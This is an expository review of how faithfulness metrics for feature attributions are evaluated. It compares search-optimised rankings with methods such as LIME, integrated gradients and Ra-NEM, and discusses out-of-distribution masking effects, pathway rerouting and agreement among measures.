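Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared search with ordinary attributions on BERT classifiers for six text datasets. They looked for the best set of tokens at each keep fraction, rather than a single ranking for all fractions, and usually allowed each method 1,000 passes through the classifier. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets, swaps visible tokens for hidden ones, and keeps each swap that improves the score.

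The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, where higher is better. The last two columns are for classifiers also trained on randomly masked texts.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search | Local search | LIME, mask-trained | Local search, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 34.0 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 16.8 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 47.8 |
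| FEVER (fact checking) | 17.8 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 15.5 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 27.0 |

Local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best of the ordinary attribution methods, lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Search has an advantage because it optimises the quantity that the test measures.

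Short film-review sentences have few enough tokens that every set could be tried. The paper's supplement gives the highest possible comprehensiveness as 56.3 points, and LIME reached 52.4, so a conventional attribution can come close to the limit on short texts. On the longer BoolQ passages, LIME scored 21 points below local search, which may not have found the best sets either.

Hase and colleagues argue that some of these high scores come from unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a classifier trained on single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which was not in the training data, so the classifier's output depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. The comprehensiveness score then depends on those factors too. Training on masked texts should reduce the problem, and it lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average.

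Comprehensiveness was generally lower for the mask-trained classifiers, which suggests that extreme predictions are easier to produce with unfamiliar inputs. It is less clear that search benefits from this more than LIME does. On SNLI, local search's lead over LIME grew. On BoolQ, the lead shrank from 21 points to 12, but LIME's score also fell, so the lead only dropped from 40% of LIME's score to 32%.

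### A network that learns to rank

Searching separately for every input is slow. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* describes Ra-NEM, a second network that learns to produce high-scoring rankings directly. Each training step randomly selects what fraction of the pixels to keep, masks all but the top-ranked ones, and adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the explained network's probability for the original class. Training does not change the explained network.

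On 1,000 photographs and four image networks, Ra-NEM's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by an average of 0.494. The difference was 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. But on VGG16, an older network, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

A related measure is the share of the picture that must be removed before the prediction changes. On ResNet-50, this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's rankings and 24.2% with RISE's. This result offers little independent support for Ra-NEM, because the measure replaced pixels with zero, as some of Ra-NEM's training did. The developers also randomised the weights of the explained network, and the attributions changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Ra-NEM therefore does more than outline the main object in the picture, but its attributions could still be wrong, because a ranking that exploited the network's reaction to masks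 would also depend on the weights.

### The same prediction by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, looked inside the network to see how an optimised ranking gets its score. For each photograph, they used gradient descent to adjust five nested masks, one per keep fraction, so that the visible part raised the class score as much as possible. These masks can leave a pixel partly visible. They averaged the five masks to get the final ranking.

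On ResNet-50, the optimised rankings had an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but their deletion area of 0.207 was the worst of all the methods. The insertion area shows that optimisation found pixels that were enough to produce the prediction under this test, but only the deletion area shows that it did not find the pixels that were necessary for it.

They also applied the optimiser to completely black images, which contain no evidence for any class. With ResNet-50, the pattern created by the masking was still enough to produce the requested prediction for 97.1% of the classes they tried.

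Another check used the network's channels, the separate feature detectors in one of its layers. Zhang and McMillan switched off the channels that most supported the original prediction, one at a time, until the class probability had fallen below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and measured the share of the area that survived:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{channels off}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}$$

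For ResNet-50, $\rho$ was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the existing methods that Zhang and McMillan list, and 0.82 for the optimised rankings. Switching off the same number of random channels barely reduced the area. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the optimised inputs affect the prediction through different channels than the complete image does. They call this pathway rerouting.

A high $\rho$ doesn't prove on its own that the ranking is wrong, since the remaining channels may also have contributed to the original prediction, though less. The black images are stronger evidence. On a vision transformer, with image patches masked instead of channels, the black-image test distinguished the optimised rankings from those of an established method, with a success rate of 99.5%. The ratio corresponding to $\rho$ was too similar to distinguish them, at 0.453 for the optimised rankings and 0.467 for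 the established method.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the full image. Its strictest version cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and lowered $\rho$ to 0.42. The insertion area was still 0.590, slightly above that of the best existing method, so optimising the score doesn't have to cause rerouting.

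All of this evidence comes from images. Text offers less room for the exploit when each word is either fully visible or fully hidden, but Hsia and colleagues showed that it is still possible, using single words they tuned to a surrogate model.

Optimizing a method for the score can also bring little gain. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, discuss DiffIG, a version of integrated gradients guided by a model trained to predict DiffIG's own insertion–deletion score. Without that guidance, DiffIG kept 96 to 99% of its best score. They credit its success mainly to averaging over many paths.

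### Definition or proxy?

Wang and Wang call the best-scoring ranking the "principled explanation" for the deletion test, because it records exactly how masking affects the model. They also object to the usual way of validating such tests, checking whether well-known attribution methods rank in a sensible order, which is circular because the tests exist to judge those methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* makes the similar but conditional claim that, if the areas define a desirable kind of faithfulness, optimising them is a principled way to produce attributions.

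Cai and colleagues take Wang and Wang's result as a warning. They argue that if a search can maximise the score, the highest-scoring sequence may show how best to disturb the model instead of how the model works.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An engineer may want to know which sensors would upset a prediction most if they failed and sent zeros. The best-scoring ranking identifies those sensors, and the strange inputs used to test it are appropriate because they will occur when sensors fail. A doctor may want to know why a complete patient record raised an alarm. The score is only indirect evidence about that, and it is useful only if the model processes the masked record in much the same way as the complete one.

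It is an empirical question whether a high score means that the attribution is right. Hase and colleagues accept optimising the score only after a model has trained on masked inputs. Zhang and McMillan compare the model's internal activity instead. Both groups accept that a ranking may be optimised, but they ask for evidence that the masked inputs are a fair guide to the original prediction.

A surprising score isn't enough to discredit the test either. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) studied image networks that use a decoder to turn raw outputs into the final prediction. Attributions computed for the final prediction didn't always score better on a deletion test than attributions for a raw output. The paper doesn't conclude that the test is wrong, because saturation, interactions between features or the masks themselves can also lower a gradient map's score. To show that the test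 fails, one would need to know the correct attribution independently.

A researcher could test this by planting a feature in the data, confirming that the model relies on it, and then searching for the ranking with the highest score. If the planted feature isn't near the top of that ranking, a ranking can score well without identifying what the model relies on.

### Do different measures agree?

If several measures rank attribution methods in the same order, the result depends less on the flaws of any one of them. Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on nine measures, using three image datasets and two networks. Besides insertion and deletion, they used three measures that correlate attribution scores with changes in the output. Faithfulness correlation uses random sets of pixels, while monotonicity correlation and the faithfulness estimate use groups of pixels masked step by step. Three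 further measures test whether the highest scores lie on the object, and the last tests whether the attribution map changes when the method explains a different class.

Their own method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. The rankings of the other methods varied more between measures. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the published averages of the 13 method variants they ran on both networks. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

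| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Deletion and faithfulness estimate | 0.93 |
| Deletion and insertion | 0.78 |
| Deletion and top-scoring pixel on the object | 0.66 |
| Deletion and monotonicity correlation | 0.08 |
| Insertion and monotonicity correlation | 0.01 |

The absolute gradient ranked last of the 13 methods on deletion but sixth on insertion. Input times gradient ranked first on monotonicity correlation, eighth on deletion and tenth on insertion. A paper that reported only one of these measures could make either method look strong or weak, depending on which it chose. Several of the 13 are close variants of one another, so the exact correlations would change with a different selection of methods.

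The object-based measures can also give a high score to a map that explains very little about why the network chose one class over another. With guided backpropagation, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 84% of the pictures. But its maps for two different classes had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical, and its scores were unrelated to the output changes in the faithfulness correlation.

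High agreement among the scores is only partly reassuring, because insertion, deletion and the three correlation measures all replaced masked pixels with the average colour of the training images. If that colour itself distorts the networks' outputs, all five scores can be wrong together.
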